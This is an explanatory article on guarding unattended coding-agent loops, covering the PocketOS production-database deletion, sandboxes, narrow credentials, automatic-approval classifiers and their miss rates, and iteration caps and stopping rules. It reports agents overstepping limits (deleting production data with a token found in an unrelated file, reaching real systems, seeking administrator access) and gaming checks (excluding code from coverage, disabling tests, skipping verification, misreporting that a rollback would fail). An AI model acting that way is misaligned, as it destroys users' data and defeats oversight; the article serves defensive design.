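PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. In an unrelated file, the agent found an access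 token that Crane had created for managing web domains. It used the token to send a single deletion request, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

The volume held both the production data and its backups, and the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

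Crane later asked the agent to explain the deletion, and it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected, which he calls a confession. A language model's explanation of its earlier actions is weak evidence of their cause, but this one fits the events, in which the agent attempted an overeager fix and misjudged what the deletion would affect. Crane adds that both Cursor's instructions and his project's rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unless asked.

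Crane doesn't say whether anyone was watching. Qu and colleagues say the deletion ran without a confirmation prompt. Nobody could be expected to read the request, understand it and stop it in nine seconds. A watching developer would have had a better chance earlier, when the agent searched for a credential in files unrelated to its task. A prompt before the deletion might also have helped, but the request identified the volume only by a code, which doesn't show whether it holds test data or the live system. The developer would have had to get suspicious because a routine task called for deleting a volume at all.

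Instructions had also failed in an earlier case. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production data despite a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the code. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told the customer, Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

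### Limiting what the agent can reach

Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defenses depend on a model's judgment. A rule in the prompt works only if the agent follows it. The safeguards below limit the agent from outside.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to the rest of the machine, whatever the cause | Files inside the sandbox, and any outside service the agent can reach |
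| No network, or a short list of approved sites | Leaks, changes to remote systems, and planted instructions from the web | Planted instructions already in the project, and misuse of an approved site |
| Narrow test credentials | Overeager or mistaken changes to production | Damage within the test system, and broader credentials left within reach |
| Separate branch | Bad code reaching the main version, including work built on an early mistake | Databases, files that git doesn't track, and data already sent elsewhere |
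| Backups the agent cannot reach | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, downtime, and changes since the last backup |
| Spending limit | The cost of repeating or extending a mistake | Harm that takes only one cheap action |

Anthropic notes that a sandbox must be configured for each new capability and that anything requiring network access breaks its isolation. Coding agents often need the network, for instance to install packages. Codex's sandbox turns network access off by default, while Claude Code's allows connections to approved domains.

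The operator also has to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that should have run without internet access. A misconfiguration left the connection open without the knowledge of Anthropic or the partner that built the tests, and models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. By the time Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September 2026, it had found a fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed until August. The runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

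Anthropic also judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and took harmful actions to complete the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise. The models were instructed to break into a target and ran without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products, so the incidents can't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do something similar. But they show that a team with far more security expertise than most developers can be wrong about whether a sandbox is closed. Anthropic suggests checking every route to the internet before starting, which applies equally to an agent loop on a laptop. Before leaving, an operator can try to reach the internet and the production database from inside the sandbox.

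Narrow credentials might have saved PocketOS, although the people involved disagree about whether they were available. Crane says every Railway token had full power over everything. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower ones but concedes that its process led users to a token with more access than they needed. In either case, the agent wasn't supposed to be using that token. Giving an agent a limited credential for its task does little to protect against damage if a more powerful one is in a nearby file.

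After his own loss, Grigorev concluded that an agent shouldn't have access to a production database. He didn't fully follow this rule, because running separate cloud accounts seemed excessive for one person. Instead, he put the new project in its own Terraform configuration and turned on settings that block deletion of the database. He also exports a backup every night to storage that neither Terraform nor the database controls.

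A separate branch lets the operator discard the commits from a bad overnight run, but only if the repository is intact. When the agent deleted 48,000 files, it also damaged the project's git repository beyond recovery, and SC Media UK reports that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup. A copy on another server, which the agent had no permission to delete or rewrite, would have preserved the history.

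Checking for changes that no task called for also helps. Abdo and Brom had an agent compare a project's files with an earlier inventory after each block of tasks. The agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, most of them caused by the researchers' own requests or the environment. The rules required it to stop all 11 times, but it stopped only four times. The agent ran and judged its own checks. A script outside the agent could instead compare the files and stop the loop, so that stopping wouldn't depend on a model's decision.

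Undoing an action has limits too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it reverse the changes. Harm still occurred in 21.2% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval at all, partly because nobody can recall a credential once it has been sent. Railway has since made deletions easier to undo by waiting 48 hours before carrying out those requested through its programming interface, as it already did for those requested on its website. The delay would have given Crane time to reverse the deletion, even if he hadn't found out until the next morning.

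A spending limit mainly protects against a loop that fails at the same task all night or keeps adding to a mistake. It does little against a deletion that takes nine seconds and costs almost nothing. The operator needs to enforce the limit outside the prompt. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which loops overran limits that appeared only in their instructions, and one reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30.

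### Automatic approval and its errors

Even a well-confined agent can take actions its operator would have refused. Automatic approval is meant to catch these actions, and Anthropic built it mainly for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks.

In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since version control makes the edits easy to inspect. Most other actions go to the classifier, which uses the user's messages and the agent's actions to decide whether the user authorized this particular action, not just whether it would help with the task. A quick check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one reasons about those. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach, but repeated blocks end an unattended run.

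Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, enough to disrupt a long run constantly. Anthropic chose to let more overeager actions through in exchange for fewer interruptions.

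The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A clearer statement of what the user allows should help, and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this on several automatic approvers. In one run under the original requests, Codex's reviewer approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions. When the researchers stated the scope explicitly, approvers allowed fewer out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer permitted ones, though those in commercial products still approved between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions. The scope statements came from the benchmark's answer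 key, and an operator writing a prompt in advance is unlikely to anticipate every boundary as well. In an unattended loop, the prompt may be the only user message the classifier receives, so it needs to include any limits the operator cares about.

Later testing suggests the classifier has improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing it for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

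That 7% can't replace the earlier 17%, because it was measured on synthetic, deliberately malicious attacks, while the 17% was measured on 52 actions by agents trying to help. It also isn't comparable to the 11% miss rate in the study of 1,053 testers, which used another set of commands. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is closer to everyday use, because users had chosen their own settings. In that comparison, sessions with automatic approval had the lower rate of unrequested harm at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

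In a test from outside Anthropic, Wu, Chen and colleagues gave agents 682 tasks in which a careless approach to a legitimate request would cause harm. Agents caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and 14.8% with Claude Code's automatic approval. The share of tasks completed safely was also lower with automatic approval, at 44.0% compared with 57.4%. The researchers used other companies' models both as the agent and inside the classifier, and ran the agent without approval in a different harness. The results are therefore a poor measure of the product Anthropic sells, but they suggest that automatic approval is no substitute for limits on what the agent can reach.

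The researchers' own system combines the two. It runs each command in a sandbox with the network off, shows a model what the command did, and then keeps the result or restores the previous state. It reduced harm to 6.7% of tasks, while adding about half a second to each command it allowed and raising the average cost of a task only slightly. But it covers only shell commands and can reverse only what happens inside the sandbox, so it still depends on the sandbox being properly isolated.

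## Why cap the number of iterations?

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but a loop inside it can still run indefinitely. Pocock tells readers to always cap the number of iterations because "infinite loops are dangerous with stochastic systems". He typically caps small tasks at 5 to 10 iterations and larger ones at 30 to 50. He doesn't explain how he chose those numbers, but simple probability shows when they make sense.

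### Why the agent can't be left to end the loop

A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt and files can lead to different code on different runs. The completion signal is generated the same way, so an agent that stopped at the right moment in a trial run may not do so the next time.

An agent can report that it is done too early, or never. Pocock once used a loop to write tests for every command in a command-line tool. After three iterations, the agent reported that it was done with all the "user-facing" commands. It had decided that the internal ones, which Pocock uses himself, didn't count. He also warns that with a vague task such as "improve this codebase", the agent might keep finding improvements forever.

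A cap protects only against a loop that runs too long. Stopping before the work is done needs a different remedy, and even a small chance of it adds up over many iterations. For example, if an agent had a 3% chance per iteration of wrongly declaring the work complete, a job that needed 30 iterations would end early about 60% of the time.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when there is little left to do. Five models were given 50 short algorithm programs and 10 larger student projects, all with code that was already clean. For ten turns, a simulated developer, itself a language model, asked them to refactor the code (restructure it without changing what it does) without saying what to change or why. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns.

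The results for the algorithm programs were as follows, with a run that never stopped counted as stopping at turn 10:

| Model | Average first turn without an edit | Lines changed up to then, relative to the original program | Edits made in turns where the reply claimed no change was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 times | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 times | 36.0% |
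| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 times | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 times | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 times | 16.0% |

Complexity, suspect code patterns and estimated technical debt all dropped sharply after the first turn and then barely changed, while coupling, the degree to which classes depend on one another, kept rising. The agents also undid some of their own work. GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13 methods or other elements per program.

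Models that left the code alone once could start editing again when the requests continued. Opus 4.8 was the first to stop, but it then changed another 6.7 times the original number of lines. The figure was 1.4 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for GPT-5.5. Part of that difference is because Opus had about seven turns left after its first stop, while GPT-5.5 had almost none.

The last column of the table is weaker evidence. Jiang and colleagues found the claims by searching replies for certain phrases, so an agent that called one part of the code clean while editing another could count as contradicting itself. The GPT figures may also be low because those models seldom said they were finished.

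The researchers deliberately used an insistent user, which they call a worst case. An agent that refactors when asked for the tenth time is arguably following instructions. The researchers also didn't check whether the code still worked. But the behavior persisted when they varied the model's reasoning effort, had a simulated expert make specific requests, and switched to large open-source projects.

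A loop applies much the same pressure, because it sends the same prompt after every iteration regardless of the agent's reply. However, each run in the study was one continuing session, so the agent's context included its earlier refusals. In Pocock's loop, a new agent starts with only what the last one wrote to disk. A repeated request would put less pressure on it, but it would also lack the earlier agent's judgment that the work was complete. The study can't show which effect is stronger.

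### An illustrative model of retrying

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task on each try. This number and the others in the model are illustrative, not measured. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2, that is 89% within 10 tries and 99% within 20.

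The chance of harm grows with the number of iterations. If each iteration has a 0.5% chance of a harmful act, such as deleting the wrong files, the chance of at least one is 4.9% over 10 iterations and 22% over 50.

These sums alone don't justify a cap. The loop stops when it succeeds, which takes five tries on average at p = 0.2, so hardly any loops would reach 50. And if the chance of success stays the same, an iteration worth running the first time is still worth running after a hundred failures. A cap makes sense only if failure is evidence that the next try is less likely to work.

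Repeated failure usually means the next try is less likely to succeed, because the agent can't complete some tasks at all. The specification may contradict itself, or the job may need a password the agent doesn't have. Suppose half of all tasks are impossible, the operator can't tell which, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing any of the others on each try. Out of 100 tasks, the 50 impossible ones will fail ten times in a row, and so will about five of the solvable ones. After ten failures, the chance that a task is solvable has therefore dropped from 50% to about 10%, and the chance that the next try succeeds is only about 2%.

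The operator should continue as long as the next iteration is expected to bring in more than it costs:

*s × p × V > c + h*

Here *s* is the updated chance that the task is solvable, *V* is the value of completing it, *c* is the cost of an iteration and *h* is its expected harm. If *V* is $100, *c* is $3 and *h* is $1 (for example, a 0.5% chance of $200 in damage), an iteration has to be worth more than $4. The first is worth $10 (0.5 × 0.2 × $100). After six failures, *s* is 20.8%, so the seventh iteration is worth $4.15. After seven, *s* is 17.3% and an eighth would be worth only $3.47, so the cap is 7. Looking further ahead wouldn't change the cap, because every failure lowers *s* and makes the next iteration worth less.

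With the same numbers, other caps would work out like this:

| Cap | Chance of completing the task | Average iterations used | Average gain or loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 4.2 | $16.90 |
| 7 | 40% | 5.5 | $17.60 |
| 10 | 45% | 7.2 | $15.70 |
| 20 | 49% | 12.5 | −$0.50 |
| 50 | 50% | 27.5 | −$60.00 |

The best cap is 7, but an operator who picks 5 or 10 loses less than $2 per task. A cap of 50 raises the success rate by only five percentage points over a cap of 10, and it turns a profit into a large loss because the loop runs all 50 iterations on every impossible task.

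The best cap depends on the operator's estimates. If the task is worth $1,000 instead of $100, the cap rises from 7 to 18. If 90% of tasks are solvable instead of half, it rises from 7 to 17. But if the harmful act would do $2,000 of damage instead of $200, expected harm is $10 per iteration, and even the first iteration costs more than it's worth. A sandbox or a narrower credential lowers expected harm, so an operator who has limited what the agent can damage can set a higher cap.

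### What agents do when a task is impossible

A cap is useful because an agent may not recognize an impossible task and stop by itself. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking repair tasks that agents could solve and breaking the environment. In one example, the agent had to fix a bug in a folder it wasn't allowed to write to. By its fifth step, Gemini 3.5 Flash had seen its edit denied, checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions, which was enough to show that it needed outside help. But it kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

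A step in this study is a single exchange between the model and its tools, not a whole iteration, and each run could last up to 80 steps. When only outside help could fix the problem, agents had enough evidence to know this after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up the whole budget. The eight models differed a lot. The two versions of GPT-5.6 never hit the limit, though they still made 10 or 11 calls too many.

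These runs also suggest that harm is more likely once an agent is stuck. Chen and colleagues looked for unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords or weakening the tests, and every one they detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. They found such requests in 3.89% of all runs and in 18.0% of runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the same pattern holds across iterations, the late iterations that a cap removes are the least likely to succeed and the most likely to do damage.

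Signs that an agent is stuck appear early enough that software could use them to stop a run. *GainCtrl* (2026) describes a learned stopping rule in which a controller reads the history of an attempt at set checkpoints, predicts how much continuing could still improve the result, and ends the attempt if the prediction falls below a threshold. An iteration cap is much cruder, but it doesn't depend on a prediction being right.

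### Retrying one task and working through a list

The cap of 7 applies to repeated tries at the same task. Pocock's loop usually works through a plan, completing one item per iteration, so later iterations aren't just retries after failure. A cap of 7 would stop the loop before it could finish a ten-item plan.

Suppose a plan has ten tasks and each iteration has an 80% chance of completing one. The loop needs 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 iterations on average. With a cap of 10, it would finish the plan only 11% of the time, because every iteration would have to succeed. It would finish 56% of the time with a cap of 12, and about 97% of the time with a cap of 16.

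This helps explain Pocock's larger numbers. At the same 80% rate, runs capped at 30 and 50 iterations would finish plans of about 20 and 35 items, respectively, roughly 97% of the time. Caps that high would be hard to justify for repeated attempts at a single bug.

One impossible task can still waste much of a generous cap. If the agent finishes the other nine tasks in about 11 iterations, it may spend the remaining five on the tenth, or nearly 40 if the cap is 50. A cap on the whole list therefore works best with a smaller cap on each task, which requires the loop to count the agent's attempts at each one.

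The 80% rate is also unlikely to hold, because each task builds on the agent's earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a setting close to Pocock's. It gave agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, and started a new session for each stage with only the files carried over. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The share of stages that passed the tests for explicitly requested features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost per stage grew 2.2 times.

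The code itself deteriorated. In 77% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Telling the agent to write clean code improved the code's initial quality but didn't slow the decline. Harder requirements in later stages may explain some of the fall in success. The agents never saw the tests or the later requirements, whereas an agent in Pocock's loop has both its tests and the full plan.

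*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the difficulty of later work from the effect of earlier code by comparing agents that continued from their own code with agents that started each round from a correct reference solution. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of rounds from the reference code, but scored only 44.0% when it continued from its own, even with credit for the best of four attempts. For most of the 13 agents, the gap was 22 to 40 points. The scoring accounts for part of the gap, since failing one round meant losing all the later ones.

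A list takes more iterations if the success rate falls during the run. If the chance of success per iteration drops by four points after each finished task, from 80% for the first to 44% for the tenth, the ten tasks need 16.7 iterations on average, compared with 12.5 if the rate stayed at 80%. The cap of 16 that looked safe would then often end the loop before the list is finished. Raising the cap would finish more tasks, but each would cost more and leave worse code for the next. It may be better to split the list into shorter runs, with a review and some cleanup between them.

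### What later attempts achieve

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n also assumes that every task is equally hard. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares the formula's predictions with results that agent developers had already published. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on one try, so the formula predicts that it would solve 86.7% within five fresh tries, but it solved 49.5%. For OpenHands, the prediction was 79.0% and the result was 44.1%. The formula overestimates success because the tasks an agent misses the first time are mostly the hard ones.

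A third agent, from the company Verdent, scored 76.1% with one try and 81.2% with three, well below the 98.6% the formula predicts. Yang's explanation is that failed attempts stayed in the agent's context window and misled later ones. That may be part of the explanation, but the other two agents also fell far short of the formula's predictions, even though they started each attempt fresh. Differences in task difficulty could therefore account for much of this gap too.

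USEagent's two figures would fit the model of solvable and impossible tasks if about half the tasks were solvable and each attempt at a solvable task succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Other patterns of difficulty would fit just as well, so this doesn't confirm the model. If the model does hold with these numbers, two failures cut the chance that a task is solvable to about 10%. With the same $100 value, $3 cost and $1 expected harm, the cap drops from 7 to 3.

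In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models 164 short programming problems and up to four chances to repair each failed answer, using the error message as a guide. The models failed 229 times on the first attempt. The first repair fixed 34% of those failures. The second fixed 14% of what remained, the third 12% and the fourth 4%. These were older models on easy problems, so the percentages won't carry over to a current agent in a large codebase. But an operator should still expect each repair to be less likely to succeed than the last wherever some problems are much harder than others.

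Evidence is mixed on whether an agent should see its failed code when it retries. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested three small models with up to eight retries. When a retry included the failed program, the model produced a nearly identical one 33% to 68% of the time, compared with 2% to 14% when it started again from the original prompt. The two smaller models solved more problems by starting again, while the largest did about equally well either way. Arimbur found that three of four models did at least as well repairing their code as starting over, and that repair used fewer tokens. Regardless of how the models retried, Verma found that about half of the possible gain came within the first two retries and almost none remained by the seventh.

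Pocock's loop falls between the two methods. The new agent starts without the failed conversation but can still read any failed code left in the repository. An operator who wants a clean second attempt has to restore the files as well as restart the agent.

Repeated changes can also make code less secure without breaking it. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), GPT-4o revised ten secure programs over ten rounds with no human review. The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each in the first rounds, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Prompts for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 38 for prompts asking for better security. The programs had no known flaws at the start, so they could only get worse, and GPT-4o is far behind current models. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) also tested GPT-4o, on 96 chains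 of revisions, and found that security declined in 28.6% of cases even when the prompts asked for stronger security.

Flaws in existing code still affect newer models. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that frontier agents working on C and C++ projects wrote secure code less often when the existing code was insecure than when it was secure. On a set of web backend tasks, secure code nearby improved the results. A loop could therefore spread good practices as well as bad ones, depending on the code its early iterations produce.

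*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) compares models by how many turns they take and how often their code both works and is secure, and concludes that extra turns don't improve security. A high cap gives an agent more chances to pass its tests, but if those tests don't cover security, it also leaves more time for flaws to build up unnoticed.

### The case against low caps

A low cap stops some runs that would have succeeded. In the illustrative model, a cap of 7 ends the run before success on 21% of the solvable tasks. This cap is the right choice on average, but the operator never finds out which of the abandoned tasks needed only one more iteration.

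Long projects provide the strongest evidence for letting agents continue. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) contains 112 programming tasks, each with many interdependent parts. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 19 of them in a single run and 28 when an outer loop made it continue. GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 16 to 24. Every model improved except the weakest, which completed none either way. These tasks are closer to working through a list than to retrying one problem, so the gains support high caps for long plans more than they support letting an agent attempt the same bug for the twentieth time.

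A model can also succeed late on a single problem. Arimbur tried four models on 50 harder problems from programming competitions. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at the first attempt, partly because it struggled with the required input and output format, but it solved eight after repairs. An operator who stopped after the first attempt would have missed those eight solutions.

Stopping too soon can be as wrong as stopping too late. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a person for help, far fewer runs used up their 80-step budget. But in ten runs, the agent asked for help and submitted no fix, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Agents finished within the budget in 98.5% of the runs where nothing was wrong or the fault was temporary, so a cap set well above what normal runs need can stop hopeless runs while rarely interrupting the others.

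A cap on iterations stops a loop even when a progress check fails, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the work. A progress check can fail especially if the agent keeps making small changes that look like improvements, as the agents in Jiang and colleagues' study did. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, objects to choosing a number at all and argues that a loop should end when it reaches its goal, stops making progress or runs out of budget. The number of iterations is a poor measure of progress, since an iteration that fixes ten tests counts the same as one that fixes none. But Macedo's own example, a loop that raises test coverage, has a maximum number of turns as well as a rule that ends it after two rounds without progress.

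A loop can reach its cap without losing the work. In Pocock's loop, the commits and the progress file remain, so the operator can read them and start another ten iterations if the agent was making progress. The main drawback of a low cap is then delay, which matters more overnight because a loop that reaches its cap at midnight does nothing until someone checks it in the morning.

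## What should stop a loop, and who should enforce it?

A loop should usually end before it reaches its cap, either because the work is finished or because the agent can't finish it. The agent's reports are unreliable in both cases. An operator who plans to leave the loop unattended therefore needs a definition of "done", rules for when to give up, and software that applies both regardless of what the agent reports.

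### Why a completion signal isn't enough

In Pocock's test-writing run, the agent declared the work done without testing the internal commands. According to Pocock, it also marked those commands for the coverage tool to ignore. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, so leaving untested lines out of the count raises the figure without adding any tests. If a tool had 1,000 lines, 300 of them in internal commands, and the tests ran the other 700, coverage would be 70%, or 100% with the internal commands ignored.

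A script that checked the coverage figure instead of the agent's message could have stopped just as early, because the agent had changed what the figure measured.

Pocock's script also has a cruder weakness in that it stops if the completion marker appears anywhere in the output. An agent that quoted the marker while explaining why it couldn't print it yet would end the loop.

Pocock recommends having git refuse any commit that fails the tests, type checks or linter, so that the agent "can't declare victory if the tests are red". This helps keep failing code out of the project's history, but the script doesn't check the commits, so the loop would still stop if an agent printed the marker with its last change uncommitted. Git also lets anyone skip such checks by adding a flag to the commit command. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and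 the agent tried again with a flag that skipped verification.

### Defining "done"

After the coverage run, Pocock concluded that the operator should state which files to include, when to stop and which edge cases count. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* has a longer list of six parts. Applied to the coverage task, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Tests run every line in the commands folder, including internal commands |
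| Check | The coverage command finishes without an error and reports 100% for that folder |
| Constraints | Existing tests still pass, and the list of files the coverage tool ignores stays the same |
| Boundaries | The agent may add tests but not edit the commands |
| Choosing the next step | Work on the file with the lowest coverage |
| If blocked | Name the commands the agent can't test, give the reasons and stop |

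The constraint on ignored files would have caught Pocock's agent. OpenAI's example is a goal to bring a checkout service's response time below 120 milliseconds without breaking any tests. An improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds doesn't meet the goal, and neither does a faster service that fails a test. If the benchmark won't run, the agent should report that instead of declaring success.

The check itself needs testing. A test can run a line of code without verifying anything about the result, so tests can cover 100% of the code and still never fail. Macedo therefore wants the agent to show that a new test fails when the bug is present and passes once it is gone.

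*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, used when agents translated a physics program from Fortran to C++. The workflow deliberately altered each translated file and confirmed that a benchmark's result changed, which showed that the benchmark used the file. The unaltered translation then had to reproduce the original program's result within a fixed tolerance.

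Their benchmarks still missed a problem. One Fortran file defined names for four levels of numerical precision, and the specification didn't explain how to translate them. Some runs turned the names into real C++ number types, and others turned them into plain integers. Both versions passed every benchmark because the translated code never used those names. Only one run flagged the file for a person instead of choosing a translation itself.

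### Who judges the result

Macedo ranks checks on a five-level "verification ladder" and used it to classify the 50 loops in the Loop Library, a public catalogue:

| Level | What decides that the work is done | Example | Loops relying mainly on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A deterministic check | A command exits without an error | 25 |
| 2 | A rule about the text | A linter finds nothing wrong | 10 |
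| 3 | Evidence from use, which may arrive late | A deployment works | 3 |
| 4 | A language model's opinion | A second model scores the work against a rubric | 11 |
| 5 | A person's approval | A developer signs off | 1 |

Only the first two levels let a loop verify its work immediately and without help. A person is the last level because the loop has to wait for them, not because people judge badly. The levels overlap somewhat. Macedo lists tests under level 3, but a test suite that gives a clear pass or fail within a minute also fits level 1.

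Macedo warns mainly against treating a model's opinion as a deterministic check. This mistake is easy to make in a script because both can return the single word "pass".

An agent is an especially poor judge of its own work. Macedo cites research in which a model graded its own output, and the grades rose while the quality stalled or fell. A misunderstanding also carries over from the work to the grading, so an agent that has decided internal commands don't count will probably decide the same thing when it reviews its own tests.

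A separate reviewer should help, but the evidence is mixed. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which a reviewer in a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the original session did, but the difference from a single review there was not significant. Separation can also fail in practice. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the reviewer was supposed to receive only a file's location and the stage of the work, but in 39 of 81 recorded prompts, the agent running the work added other text, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them.

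By Macedo's count, 70% of the catalogued loops rely mainly on a deterministic check or a rule, and 74% name their end states, such as success, no work needed, blocked, stalled and exhausted. Only 18% use one agent to do the work and another to check it, though most of the 11 loops that depend on a model's assessment have a separate checker or critic.

These figures describe loops that people chose to publish, and one person classified them from their catalogue entries. The figures don't show how the loops behave when run. A loop can list "exhausted" as an end state and still let the agent decide when that applies.

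The built-in goal commands also rely on a model's judgment. In Codex, the model doing the work marks its own goal complete, but it is instructed to first compare the goal with test results and other evidence. Claude Code uses a separate, smaller model to check whether the goal has been met. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this model can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what appears in the conversation.

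Anthropic therefore advises writing a condition that the agent's own output can show has been met. If Pocock's agent had shown a coverage report of 100%, the evaluator could easily have accepted it. The evaluator would have had a better chance of noticing any change to the list of ignored files if the condition had also required the agent to show that the list was unchanged.

Claude Code offers a Stop hook for deterministic checks. The hook is a script or prompt that runs each time the agent finishes a turn and decides whether the agent may stop. A script can run the tests itself, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent to display the results.

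### When to give up

A loop also needs rules for stopping before the work is done. The most useful rule is to stop when the agent is no longer making progress. Claude Code pauses a goal after several turns in a row without tool use, and Codex skips the next automatic turn after just one. Both rules catch an agent that only writes messages, but they miss one that keeps making pointless edits, as the models in Jiang and colleagues' study did. It is better to measure progress by the result of the check, as Macedo's test-coverage loop does.

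Repeated failure is a narrower sign of trouble. CodeScribe, a program by Dhruv and colleagues that starts agents and passes work between them, rejects a tool request that has failed repeatedly. After several model calls in a row fail, it tells the agent to report what is blocking it instead of continuing.

Limits on time, tokens and money catch different problems. A command that hangs can run all night without using any tokens, so only a time limit will end it. Token and money limits differ because tokens vary in price. At the rates Dhruv and colleagues give for Claude Opus 5, a million tokens cost $25 when the model writes them, $5 when it reads them as ordinary input and $0.50 when it rereads them from a cache. In their Opus runs, more than 90% of input tokens came from the cache. A token limit would mostly have counted these cheaper tokens, whereas a dollar limit would have measured actual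 spending.

Dhruv and colleagues also limited how far agents could get ahead of human review. An agent could not start a new group of files while three finished groups awaited approval or any waiting group contained a failed file.

Repeated refusals by automatic approval are another warning sign. In an interactive session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and users can't change either threshold. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, though the limit also guards against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

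False alarms alone would rarely reach the larger limit of 20 blocks. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on ordinary actions, so 20 wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 actions.

However, the denial limit may not stop an unattended run. Anthropic originally said that the program ended a non-interactive run at the limit, since nobody was there to ask. According to its current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, unless the operator has supplied a tool to answer permission prompts. In a loop like Pocock's, the counts also restart with each new session. An operator who wants repeated refusals to end the loop has to make the script count them.

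### What the tools enforce

Claude Code and Codex have several other limits, but software enforces only some of them:

| Limit | What it covers | What applies it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--max-turns` in Claude Code | Rounds of tool use in one non-interactive run | The program | The run exits with an error |
| `--max-budget-usd` in Claude Code | Spending in one non-interactive run, including any helper agents | The program | The run ends with an error, and background helpers stop |
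| A clause in a Claude Code goal, such as "or stop after 20 turns" | Turns or time | The evaluator, from the conversation | The evaluator has to recognize that the limit has arrived |
| The budget of a Codex goal | Use of the goal's budget | The system | Codex should stop new work, summarize its progress and identify the next step |

The first two have no limit by default. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this as acceptable for a well-defined task but recommends a budget for agents in production.

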